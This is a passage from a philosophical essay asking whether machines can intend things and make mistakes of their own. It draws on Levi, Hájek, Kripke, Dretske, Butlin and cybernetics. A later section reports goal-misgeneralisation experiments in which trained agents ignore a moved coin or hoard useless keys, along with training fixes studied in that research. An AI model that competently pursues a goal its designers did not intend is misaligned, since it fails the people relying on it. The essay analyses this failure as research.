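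Levi argues for this with a bet. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she orders the red. She controls the order, so she comes out ahead if she buys the bet at any price below £10 and then orders the red. Her fair price is therefore the full £10, the same as for a certainty. If the price at which she would bet measures how probable she thinks something is, she must be certain that she will order the red. She can then no longer regard ordering the white as a serious possibility, so it is not one of her options. Principles of rational choice are supposed to narrow down a person's options, but she has only one left.

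Levi says that probabilities for one's own choices are useless for deliberation, not that they are contradictory. He thinks they make sense only when the person isn't the one choosing. The diner could offer ordinary odds on the red if a friend were ordering for her.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects nearly every step of this argument. He argues that the betting argument fails because a bet can affect the outcome being bet on. He is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less sure if falling asleep would win him a million dollars, because he would lie awake worrying about it. He also argues that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may have to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. Finally, he denies that becoming certain that you won't take an option makes it unavailable,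 so a diner who is certain that she will choose the red wine can still choose the white.

People seem to have such probabilities while they deliberate. In one of Hájek's examples, a person is deciding between job offers from two universities. If one university's dean adds $10,000 to the salary, the candidate would naturally think it more likely that she will go there, although she hasn't finished deliberating. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps adjusting the probabilities of her own options, raising those that look better than her present state of indecision, until one is close to certain.

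Hájek seems right that being certain about a choice doesn't remove the ability to choose differently. But part of Levi's view remains. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, takes the disputed thesis to say that it is not rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do. This thesis is about using a prediction, and someone can have a prediction without using it. For example, a diner who orders the red wine because she predicts that she will order it has not really considered which wine she would like.

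Levi's thesis concerns people who are still deciding. An intention settles the question of what to do, and defenders of the thesis allow that a person may predict her choice once she has made it. So even if Levi is right, it doesn't follow that someone who intends to do something must think she might not do it.

### An agent that takes five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant study a formal agent whose knowledge of itself leads it to choose badly. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. It reasons about itself as part of the world, so it may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, it can't calculate the value of taking it in the usual way. That calculation uses the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Since the agent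 gives taking the ten a probability of zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A version that relies on proofs is worse, because the agent reaches a definite but wrong answer. Its program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes five, the payoff is x, and if the agent takes ten, the payoff is y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The payoff is whatever the agent takes, so it should take the ten, but Demski and Garrabrant show that it takes the five if the search is long enough.

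The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", it is

□(□P → P) → □P

If one can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then one can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes five, the payoff is five, and if the agent takes ten, the payoff is zero".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it and takes the five.
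2. The payoff is then five, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the ten, and in this logic an "if ... then" statement with a false first part counts as true.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own logic can establish this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent takes the five because it has proved that it would get nothing if it took the ten, and that statement is true only because it takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, since every step of the proof is valid.

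Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent a little less sure of itself often makes no difference. If it is 95 per cent sure that it faces this problem, the same reasoning can still apply within that 95 per cent. Doubt can also make the alternatives look worse than they are. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it pictures itself doing so while insane. If it always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, even though it thinks it might go right.

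A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns what happens. But an action taken rarely and at random can have different results from the same action taken habitually. In another of their examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. What the applicant learned from rare thefts would therefore mislead her about the consequences of stealing habitually.

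Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to get stuck in this way. They use the case to show that no one has a satisfactory account of how an agent inside the world should reason about actions it won't take. People do this easily. Someone who is certain that she will take the ten can still see that the five would leave her with less. The formal agent lacks a way of assessing the five and the ten that doesn't depend on which one it is going to take. Deliberation needs alternatives that the agent can compare, as in Yudkowsky's planner, which is different from needing doubt about the outcome.

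### Doubt and confidence

The debate about intention and belief has mostly been about whether someone can intend to do something while doubting that he will do it. Davidson's carbon copier doubts that he is making ten legible copies, and Davidson concludes that someone can intend to do a thing without believing that he is doing it or will do it. Paul Grice took the opposite side in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because the police will question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener is entitled to complain that he should have said he intended to go if he was not in prison, or that he hoped to go.

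Grice's example is about what people say, and Davidson can reply that the man misled his listener by leaving out something important. Núñez points out that someone can be fairly confident of success and still prepare for failure. In his example, a person intends to walk to work before the rain starts and is 99 per cent sure she will. She takes an umbrella anyway, because getting wet would be terrible and carrying it is only a slight nuisance. She intends to stay dry by arriving before the rain, but she doesn't plan as though she were certain to succeed.

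Grice thinks that intending rules out serious doubt, while Davidson and Núñez think that it allows doubt. Neither view supports a sceptic who says that an agent must believe it might fail, because that sceptic is claiming that intending requires doubt. Nothing in these examples suggests that it does. People often want to be rid of doubts like the carbon copier's, and if he bought a better pen and became certain of making all ten copies, he would still intend to make them.

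Believing that one may fail isn't enough for intention either. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman imagines an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he has to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, both shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but because each target is hard to hit, he judges that his best chance of hitting one is to go for both. He hits the first target, and does so intentionally, since he wanted to hit it and succeeded through skill.

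If he intended to hit the first target, he must also have intended to hit the second, because his attitude to each was the same. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, and Bratman thinks that a reasonable person's intentions must together be consistent with her beliefs. Since the man is not being unreasonable, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. He was trying to hit each target without a settled plan to hit it. Some philosophers instead say that he had both intentions, and loosen the demand for consistency. He knew that he might miss, so on either view what matters is what he can do with these attitudes in his planning.

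### Outcomes that depend on the agent and outcomes that do not

Success can be certain because the agent is going to act. A pharmacist who always checks the label will check it tonight, and she is sure that she will. Lavin's point about the perfect agent applies here too. If this kind of certainty ruled out intention, only a careless pharmacist could intend to check a label. The outcome still depends on what the careful pharmacist does, because the label would go unchecked if she didn't look at it, even if there is no real chance that she won't.

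Other outcomes are certain whatever the agent does. Nobody who understands the situation can intend that the sun will rise tomorrow. She can want it to rise and make plans that rely on it, but there is nothing for her to do about it. The dispositions that Núñez describes would have nothing to work on, since she couldn't look for means or check whether her efforts were succeeding. (Formal definitions of intention can express the difference by comparing how probable an outcome is under each of the agent's choices.)

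In these cases, the agent's belief that the outcome does not depend on her rules out intention. The clerk behind the jammed door thinks it is up to her whether she stays, so she can turn down an invitation in order to stay. Jones is in the same position because he knows nothing about Black. Once the clerk tries the handle and realizes she is locked in, she can be glad to stay or resigned to it, but it is hard to see how she could still intend to stay. She could still intend not to make a fuss, because that does depend on her.

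The same test explains why a person can intend something impossible. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. A result that Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 implies that nobody can do this. Hobbes had no chance of success, but he drew and revised diagrams in order to square the circle. Someone who knows and accepts the proof can draw the same diagrams for amusement, but she can't intend to square the circle by drawing them.

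No one can intend to have been born in March. The reason may be that people normally know they can't affect the past, rather than that intentions must concern the future. Michael Dummett described a tribe whose young men go away to hunt lions and prove their bravery. Their chief performs dances to make them brave, and he keeps dancing after the hunt, while they are travelling home. He is wrong to think that dancing can affect how brave they were, but he seems to dance with the intention that they should have been brave. Some facts about the past do depend on what people do later, so a writer can finish her book with the intention that last year's research should not have been a waste of time.

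Núñez argues that people can intend even what they believe they do not control. For example, he intends that he and his friends meet for beers on Friday, although they may have better things to do. He can invite them, try to persuade them and keep the evening free. He invites them so that they will come, and he will send another message if the first gets no answer. This counts against the view, which some philosophers would take, that he intends only to invite them and hopes they will come. He doesn't control whether they come, but he expects his efforts to make it more likely. If he thought nothing he did could affect who came, his intention would be much harder to distinguish from a hope.

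To intend an outcome, an agent has to think that her action would help to bring it about, but she need not believe that the outcome would be different without her. Suppose a soldier in a firing squad knows that the other nine will not miss. The prisoner will die whatever the soldier does, but if the soldier aims at the heart and fires, he surely intends to kill, and he believes that his shot will be part of what causes the death. The woman waiting for sunrise does not believe that she is helping to bring it about.

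None of this requires doubt or an undetermined future. A parcel robot that never fails is like the careful pharmacist, since the parcel reaches room 12 because of what the robot does. Suppose instead that a conveyor carries the robot to room 12 however its wheels turn. If the robot's planner represents this correctly, it has nothing to plan, and the robot can no longer intend to deliver the parcel. If the robot's map omits the conveyor, the planner will keep choosing routes and correcting the steering, much as the clerk arranges her evening without knowing about the door. The cart that follows a painted line doesn't represent how its actions would contribute to a delivery, so the chance of dropping its parcel doesn't bring it any closer to intending a delivery.

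## Whether a machine can make a mistake of its own

A sceptic can grant that a parcel robot often goes wrong and still say that the only standard it misses is its makers'.

Alan Turing (1950) discussed an even stronger claim, that machines cannot make mistakes at all. He thinks this confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers often ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, mathematical fictions that by definition never break down. An error of conclusion can happen while every part is working, as when a machine types out a false sentence or equation. Turing imagines a machine that types "0 = 1" over and over. He also imagines one that generalises from past cases, as scientists do, and says we must expect any such method to lead to a false result occasionally.

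"Machines never make mistakes" is true only of errors of functioning in abstract machines. But neither errors of functioning nor errors of conclusion give a machine a standard of its own. An error of functioning is a departure from the machine's design, and the design is what its makers wanted. Turing says an error of conclusion can arise only when "some meaning is attached to the output signals", but he doesn't say who attaches it. If the people reading the printout do, then a machine that prints "0 = 1" has only printed marks that are false in their notation.

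### Machines that cannot bend

Ludwig Wittgenstein observes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), sections 193 and 194, that when we think about how a machine works, all its future movements can seem to be in it already. Someone who looks at a drawing of two meshed gears works out that if one turns clockwise, the other must turn anticlockwise, without considering that a tooth might snap or the metal might melt. Wittgenstein says that we are then using the machine, or the drawing, as a symbol for a certain way of moving. The symbol determines the movement much as a formula determines the twenty-fifth square number. Nothing determines the movement of real gears in that way, and if they jam, we don't conclude that the drawing was wrong.

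This explains why it sounds undeniable that a machine does only what its construction dictates, as it is for the machine in the drawing, which cannot rust. But the remark also raises a problem for anyone who thinks machines have standards of their own. The drawing sets a standard for how the gears should turn only because of how we use it, and it is hard to see what in the metal could set one.

Saul Kripke developed the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A calculator that has so far handled only numbers below 57 might display 5 when someone enters 68 and 57. If its makers meant it to add, it has malfunctioned, but if they meant it to compute quus, it is working correctly. Examining its parts doesn't settle the matter, because an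 engineer may find that a wire melted, but the designer could have chosen the wire because it would melt. Kripke concluded that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer had in mind, and is not a property of the machine as a physical object.

The same is true of the dropped parcel. A laboratory that tests packaging might order an identical robot, with the same worn gripper, to find out how well parcels survive a fall. The same slip in the same corridor would be a failed delivery for the hotel but a successful test for the laboratory.

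A defender can point to the destination stored in the robot's memory, which is still room 12 when the parcel is on the floor. But something has to make that entry a destination rather than a place to avoid. The obvious answer is that the planner uses it to choose routes that end there. Kripke could reply that the planner's workings are also physical behaviour, with faults of their own, and ask which of those workings count as correct.

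Kripke's main target, though, was people. Someone who has only ever added small numbers has given finitely many answers, and she tends to make some mistakes when carrying. Kripke found no fact about her that makes her mean plus rather than quus. His own solution was that other people count her as adding because her answers mostly agree with theirs. A sceptic who uses the argument to show that machines get their standards from others must therefore explain why people don't as well.

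### What a state is for

One reply to Kripke appeals to history. A heart that beats too weakly to move blood is malfunctioning, although nobody designed it. On a widely held view in the philosophy of biology, this is because the heart's function is to pump blood, and it has that function because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske extended this idea to states that carry information. A state whose function is to indicate something can perform that function badly, and then it misrepresents.

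Dretske's best-known example is a marine bacterium whose internal magnets line it up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so the bacteria swim down, away from the surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them the right way round, they swim up and die. It seems natural to say the bar magnet misled them, even though nothing in them broke and no designer's plan went wrong.

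But the function of the internal magnets may be just to line the bacterium up with the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly next to the bar magnet and misrepresented nothing. Dretske doubted that so simple a creature could settle the matter, and looked to animals that learn. Millikan's solution was to consider how the rest of the organism uses the signal. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped earlier bacteria survive only when there was less oxygen in that direction. The signal is therefore supposed to point to water with less oxygen, and next to the bar magnet it is false.

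This would answer Kripke, because a machine's past isn't contained in its present workings and need not include anyone's intentions. It also distinguishes machines that learn from those that don't. A thermostat's history consists of engineers choosing its parts, so the standard still seems to be theirs, whereas a system that learns has been changed by its own successes and failures.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory of action that Dretske built on this idea. A bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and comes to peck at them selectively. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck when in that state, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. For Dretske, the state then represents a red pellet, and the pecking it causes is an action. Dennett asked why learning should be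 needed, when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin replies that without this requirement thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, but he admits that this answer isn't satisfying.

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be learned and nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

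### Learning from reward

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. For each training picture, it assigned probabilities to the categories and then adjusted its internal connections using the correct label. It came to output "panda" because some pattern inside it was correlated with pictures of pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but no goal. If AlexNet labels a panda as a gibbon, it has performed its function badly, but it has no goal that it has failed to reach.

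He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward after each action and is never told what the right action was. Its actions also affect which situation it faces next. In one version, called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate in the direction of the error

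R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a parcel robot learns in this way, with a reward of 1 for entering room 12, a discount of 0.9, every estimate starting at zero, and each correction removing the whole error. On the first successful run, the error for the step from the corridor into the room is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for that step rises to 1. On the next run, taking the lift to the corridor brings no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for taking the lift rises to 0.9. The robot comes to take the lift because it leads towards room 12.

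Butlin thinks this kind of learning gives the whole system a goal. On his view, an entity is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to good performance over a stretch of interaction. Its individual actions can then be better or worse by a standard that its own history produced. A robot with a hand-written planner doesn't meet this condition, however well it plans, so when it fails to make a delivery, it fails only by its designer's standard.

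The engineers still choose the reward, but that doesn't seem to settle whether the standard now belongs to the machine. A sceptic may say that the machine is still borrowing the engineers' standard. But a guide dog's trainers also choose what to reward, and the dog can make its own mistakes at a kerb.

A mimic is a harder case. Engineers could record what the trained robot does in every situation, then train a second system to do exactly the same by giving it the correct answers. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent. He also holds that a system remains an agent after its engineers switch off further learning, because past learning still explains what it does. And he accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

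So if both robots took the same wrong turning, one would have made a mistake of its own and the other would only have failed to do what its makers wanted. A difference in history can matter in this way, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. But an intention guides planning and action in the present. If two systems search the same routes, reject the same ones and correct themselves in the same way, it is hard to believe that only one of them is trying to reach a destination. History may be a better guide to what a part is for than to whether a system intends something.

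Butlin's test also excludes a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, because during that training its outputs don't affect its later inputs. He notes that developers sometimes train such models further by reinforcement learning. On his view, some of these could be agents, provided the training is sensitive to how earlier outputs make later success possible.

### Beliefs and breakdowns

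On another approach, a machine has beliefs and aims if describing it that way is informative, whatever its history. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, defended this view in a draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976). He held that ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, although he thought ascription most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

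Dennett's version came from thinking about chess computers. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he argued that one can predict what such a computer will do from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, assuming it will act sensibly on them. An opponent normally does best with the third method. He reserved the physical method mostly for breakdowns, as when a computer won't work because it is full of flood water.

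This gives a rough way to sort a machine's errors. Suppose the hotel's map has two doors swapped, and the robot leaves the parcel for room 12 in room 14. If we say that it believes room 14 is room 12, we can predict that it will report a successful delivery and make the same mistake tomorrow. McCarthy pointed out that programmers often find such faults by first diagnosing a false belief and then looking for where the program stores it. If water gets into the controller and the robot turns in circles, no set of beliefs and aims predicts the circling, and an engineer has to look at the circuits.

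The slipping gripper falls between these cases. The slip has a physical explanation, but so does a golfer's twitch. If the robot detects that its load is lighter, turns round and picks the parcel up, the description in terms of aims still predicts what it does. The slip is then a failure of execution by a system that is still pursuing its goal.

Some machines have to be open to error to do their job. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) considers HAL, the fictional computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and thinks it comes close to a contradiction to call HAL both heuristically programmed and incapable of error. A heuristic program handles a problem too large to search completely by leaving some possibilities unexamined, so it always risks missing the one that matters. Dennett quotes Turing's remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The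 argument applies only to large problems, since a program for noughts and crosses can examine every continuation and never lose. A chess program can lose its queen because it stopped searching one move too soon, even though every circuit worked and the program ran exactly as written.

Such a blunder is also hard to attribute to the programmers. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett argues that the credit belongs to Deep Blue and not to its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, because Deep Blue found the winning moves and Hsu would never have dared to play some of them. If he is right, an oversight also belongs to Deep Blue when it misses a reply that Hsu didn't see either. Dennett adds that this doesn't make Deep Blue morally responsible, which he thinks would require at least beliefs and desires about its own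 beliefs and desires.

On this approach, a description of the machine's aim has to cover many runs to predict well. Someone who has watched the robot make two hundred deliveries to the rooms on its labels has good reason to say, when it stalls on the ramp, that it was trying to reach room 12. This is a reply to the objection that the machine's standard belongs to whoever finds the description useful. If the observer chose a new aim to fit every run, Korsgaard's problem would return and no run could be a failure. It remains uncertain how to identify the goal of a system that has mostly failed.

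### Whether only living things make mistakes

David Oderberg, Jonathan Hill and colleagues have developed a theory that making mistakes is characteristic of living things. They argue that organisms get things wrong, whereas atoms and molecules simply follow physical law, so any error is the physicist's. They also distinguish mistakes from mere failures. A mistake is something an agent makes, not something that just happens, and they define a minimal biological agent to specify what can make one. If only living things can make mistakes, a machine can fail or break down, but any mistake involved is made by the people who built it or use it.

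The contrast with physics doesn't exclude machines, because the molecules in a bacterium obey the same laws as those in a gripper. Something can obey every physical law and still break a rule, as Fix's contrast between gravity and traffic law showed. Turing separates "laws of behaviour" from "rules of conduct" in much the same way.

Organisms have to keep themselves alive, and this gives them a standard that no designer supplied. A bacterium that swims into poisonous water dies, which is bad for it whatever anyone else wants, whereas a thermostat loses nothing when it overheats a room. This is a better reason for giving organisms a special place than a stipulation about the word "mistake", and it explains why the bacteria seem to have gone wrong when the bar magnet drew them upwards.

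The biological view, however, is too narrow as an account of all mistakes. A woman who adds 68 and 57 and gets 115 has made a mistake even if the wrong answer does her no harm, or saves her from a crash by sending her to a later train. Her answer is a mistake because she was trying to add the numbers and 115 is not their sum. A defender of the biological view can say that only a living thing could have been trying to add, but the defender still has to argue for that claim.

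A robot might also maintain itself. It could look for its charger, replace its own worn parts and avoid stairs because a fall would destroy it. If avoiding destruction gives the bacterium a standard, it is not obvious why it shouldn't give the robot one. A defender of the theory could accept that it does, but then the requirement is self-maintenance rather than life. Denying it only because the robot isn't alive would merely stipulate that life is required. The same choice applies to Fix's claim that only organisms have capacities. A defender might still show that mistakes depend on some further feature of organisms, such as the way they grow and continually rebuild themselves.

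### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that tests these theories. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, without training the agent further. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before.

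In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has suffered a failure of capability instead. One agent's designers wanted it to reach a coin and rewarded it for doing so. The reward function was therefore not at fault when the agent ran past the coin, but by the designers' standard the agent failed each time it did.

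Whether it also failed by its own standard depends on the theory. An observer who wants to predict its movements will say it aims to move right, and by that standard it succeeded. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was instead heading for the end wall by making that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The historical theories seem to imply the opposite, that the agent failed by its own standard as well as the designer's. Running right persisted through training only because it led to the coin and so earned a reward. On Millikan's approach, the purpose of running right is therefore to reach the coin, and moving the coin is like holding up the bar magnet. On Butlin's account, the agent's goal is reward, which it also missed.

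The historical theories explain how the agent came to run right, but they are less convincing about what it was trying to do once the coin had moved. A shopper who picks up duck eggs by mistake still has hen's eggs on her list, which is why she would put the duck eggs back. Nothing comparable seems to have directed this agent towards the coin. It is also doubtful that the agent intended to go right, because it was a network that turned each screen image into a move, and the experiment doesn't show that it planned anything.

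The training method offers one candidate for an internal standard. It uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran on past that point. So by the critic's estimates, the actor did the wrong thing every time. But the critic only helps to train the actor and doesn't choose moves in play, so its estimates were not an aim that the agent followed and failed to reach.

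Another of their experiments produced something closer to a mistake of the agent's own. The agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the corner of the screen. This behaviour failed by the designer's standard. It also failed by the aim that best explains the rest of what the agent did, which was to collect keys, because chasing pictures of keys it already held gained it no new ones.

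Langosco and colleagues make the idea of pursuing the wrong goal precise by comparing two explanations of a system's path. Either the system is an agent pursuing some reward, or it is a device following a fixed rule with no goal. They count a system as misgeneralising its goal if its paths are on average more probable under the agent explanation and its reward is low. They tested this in a small grid. When a system went to where the goal used to be, its path was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. When a system had memorised one route and moved at random once its starting point changed, they put the probability that it was an agent at about 7 per cent. This is close to a mathematical form of Dennett's approach, though they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

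### What counts as failing, and how training affects it

An agent can collect coins without aiming at them. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar baseline to measure how often an agent that can't see the coin would reach it by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. So most of its successes by the designer's standard may have been lucky, which makes them as poor a guide to its aims as its failures.

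These figures also leave open how low a reward must be to count as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. Someone has to choose what to compare the agent's performance with, since an agent that finds 59 per cent of the coins does badly compared with a perfect player but slightly better than the baseline. What counts as low reward therefore depends on what the designers or users expect, even if the agent's goal does not.

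Varied training helps the agent learn to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it was much more likely to do so if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original result, then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. After training, this agent found coins wherever they were.

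In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically when a few unusual levels are enough to teach an agent the right goal. In some training levels, such as those with the coin at the end, whatever is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. In the others, an agent pursuing the wrong goal can lose a significant part of its reward. Let α be the proportion of training levels of the second kind, and let ε be how far short of the best possible average score training may stop, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if the coin is out of place in 1 per cent of the levels and training may stop 2 per cent short of the best score, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1 per cent, which is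 within the allowed shortfall.

The original experiment is an extreme case of the theorem. The coin was never out of place in training, so α was effectively zero, and even perfect training could have produced an agent that only ran to the right. No training score could have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most any agent could get there. An imagined adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary moves the coin away from the end. The researchers prove that an agent which comes within ε of the best possible result on this test can fall at most ε short of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. But in their experiments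 in small grid worlds, standard training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralisation, and existing regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too. The method also needs levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and a reward that is reliable in those levels. It makes an agent more likely to pursue what its designers want, but this doesn't show whether the standard the agent then has is its own or theirs.

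Agents that set their own targets can also wrongly estimate that a target is reachable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a "feasibility delusion" and studies it in agents that propose places to reach and plan towards them. Adding an estimator that rejects bad targets reduces these delusions, and the paper argues that having fewer of them reduces both failures of capability and pursuit of the wrong goal. Such a false estimate is an error of conclusion in Turing's sense, but it doesn't depend on a person reading a printout, because the agent itself acts on the estimate and sets out for somewhere it cannot reach.

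## How feedback systems correct errors, and what goal a failing system has

Agents that learn from reward get their goals, if they have any, from errors they made in training. In an older theory, a machine has a purpose if its current error, the gap between its present state and some final state, controls what it does next. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed this theory in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wanted to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves.

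"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies its own energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. All other active behaviour is random. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal alter it while it is happening. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any such signal to reach its muscles in time, whereas an amoeba keeps responding to whatever it is following. Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where a mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

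Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. People build both clocks and target-seeking torpedoes for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't lead to any particular final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because its course depends on where its target is.

This partly explains what it could mean for a machine to have its own standard. If a clock loses ten minutes a day, nothing in it responds to the error, which matters only to the people who read the clock. A clock that picks up a radio time signal and moves its hands to match does respond to its error. By the 1943 criteria, it has a purpose that the ordinary clock lacks, even though both tell the time.

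Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that purpose in their sense is compatible with determinism, so the torpedo can have a purpose even if it could not have turned the other way.

### A loop that settles and a loop that does not

In negative feedback, a machine's error produces a response that tends to reduce the error. Suppose the parcel robot has to stop at the door of room 12 and is 80 centimetres short of it. At each step it measures the gap and moves towards the door by *k* times that distance, so that

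new gap = (1 − *k*) × old gap

With *k* = 0.5 the robot halves the gap each time. With *k* = 2.5 it overcorrects.

| Step | Position when *k* = 0.5 | Position when *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 cm short | 80 cm short |
| 1 | 40 cm short | 120 cm past |
| 2 | 20 cm short | 180 cm short |
| 3 | 10 cm short | 270 cm past |
| 4 | 5 cm short | 405 cm short |

In the second case every correction is in the right direction but far too large, so the robot ends up further away each time. With *k* = 1.5 the robot also overshoots the door, but each overshoot is half the size of the last, so it soon settles there.

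Delay can keep a system from settling even when its corrections are the right size. Suppose the robot moves by exactly the gap it measured, but the measurement is always one step old. It then swings forever between 80 centimetres short of the correct position and 80 centimetres past it, passing through that position every third step without stopping.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine of this kind that steers by the light from a moving target. If it overshoots badly when the target moves, it gets an even stronger signal to turn back. If it overshoots again, its swings grow and it misses the target. They compare the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. At rest the patient seems normal, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills.

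Line 3 of the sceptic's argument is that anything that does only what its construction dictates can neither fail nor change its mind. The overshooting robot is a counterexample. None of its parts is broken and its program runs exactly as written, yet it never stops at the door. The sceptic can reply that this is a failure only for the engineers, who chose what the robot should measure. But each swing depends on the robot's distance from the door, and would still depend on it if the engineers stopped caring about the delivery.

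The patient is a clearer case of execution failure. He intends to drink throughout, but his hand swings and he spills the water. The similarity between his movements and the machine's does not show that the machine intends anything. We know the patient intends to drink largely from other evidence, such as his agreeing to do it and his annoyance at the mess.

### Taylor's objections

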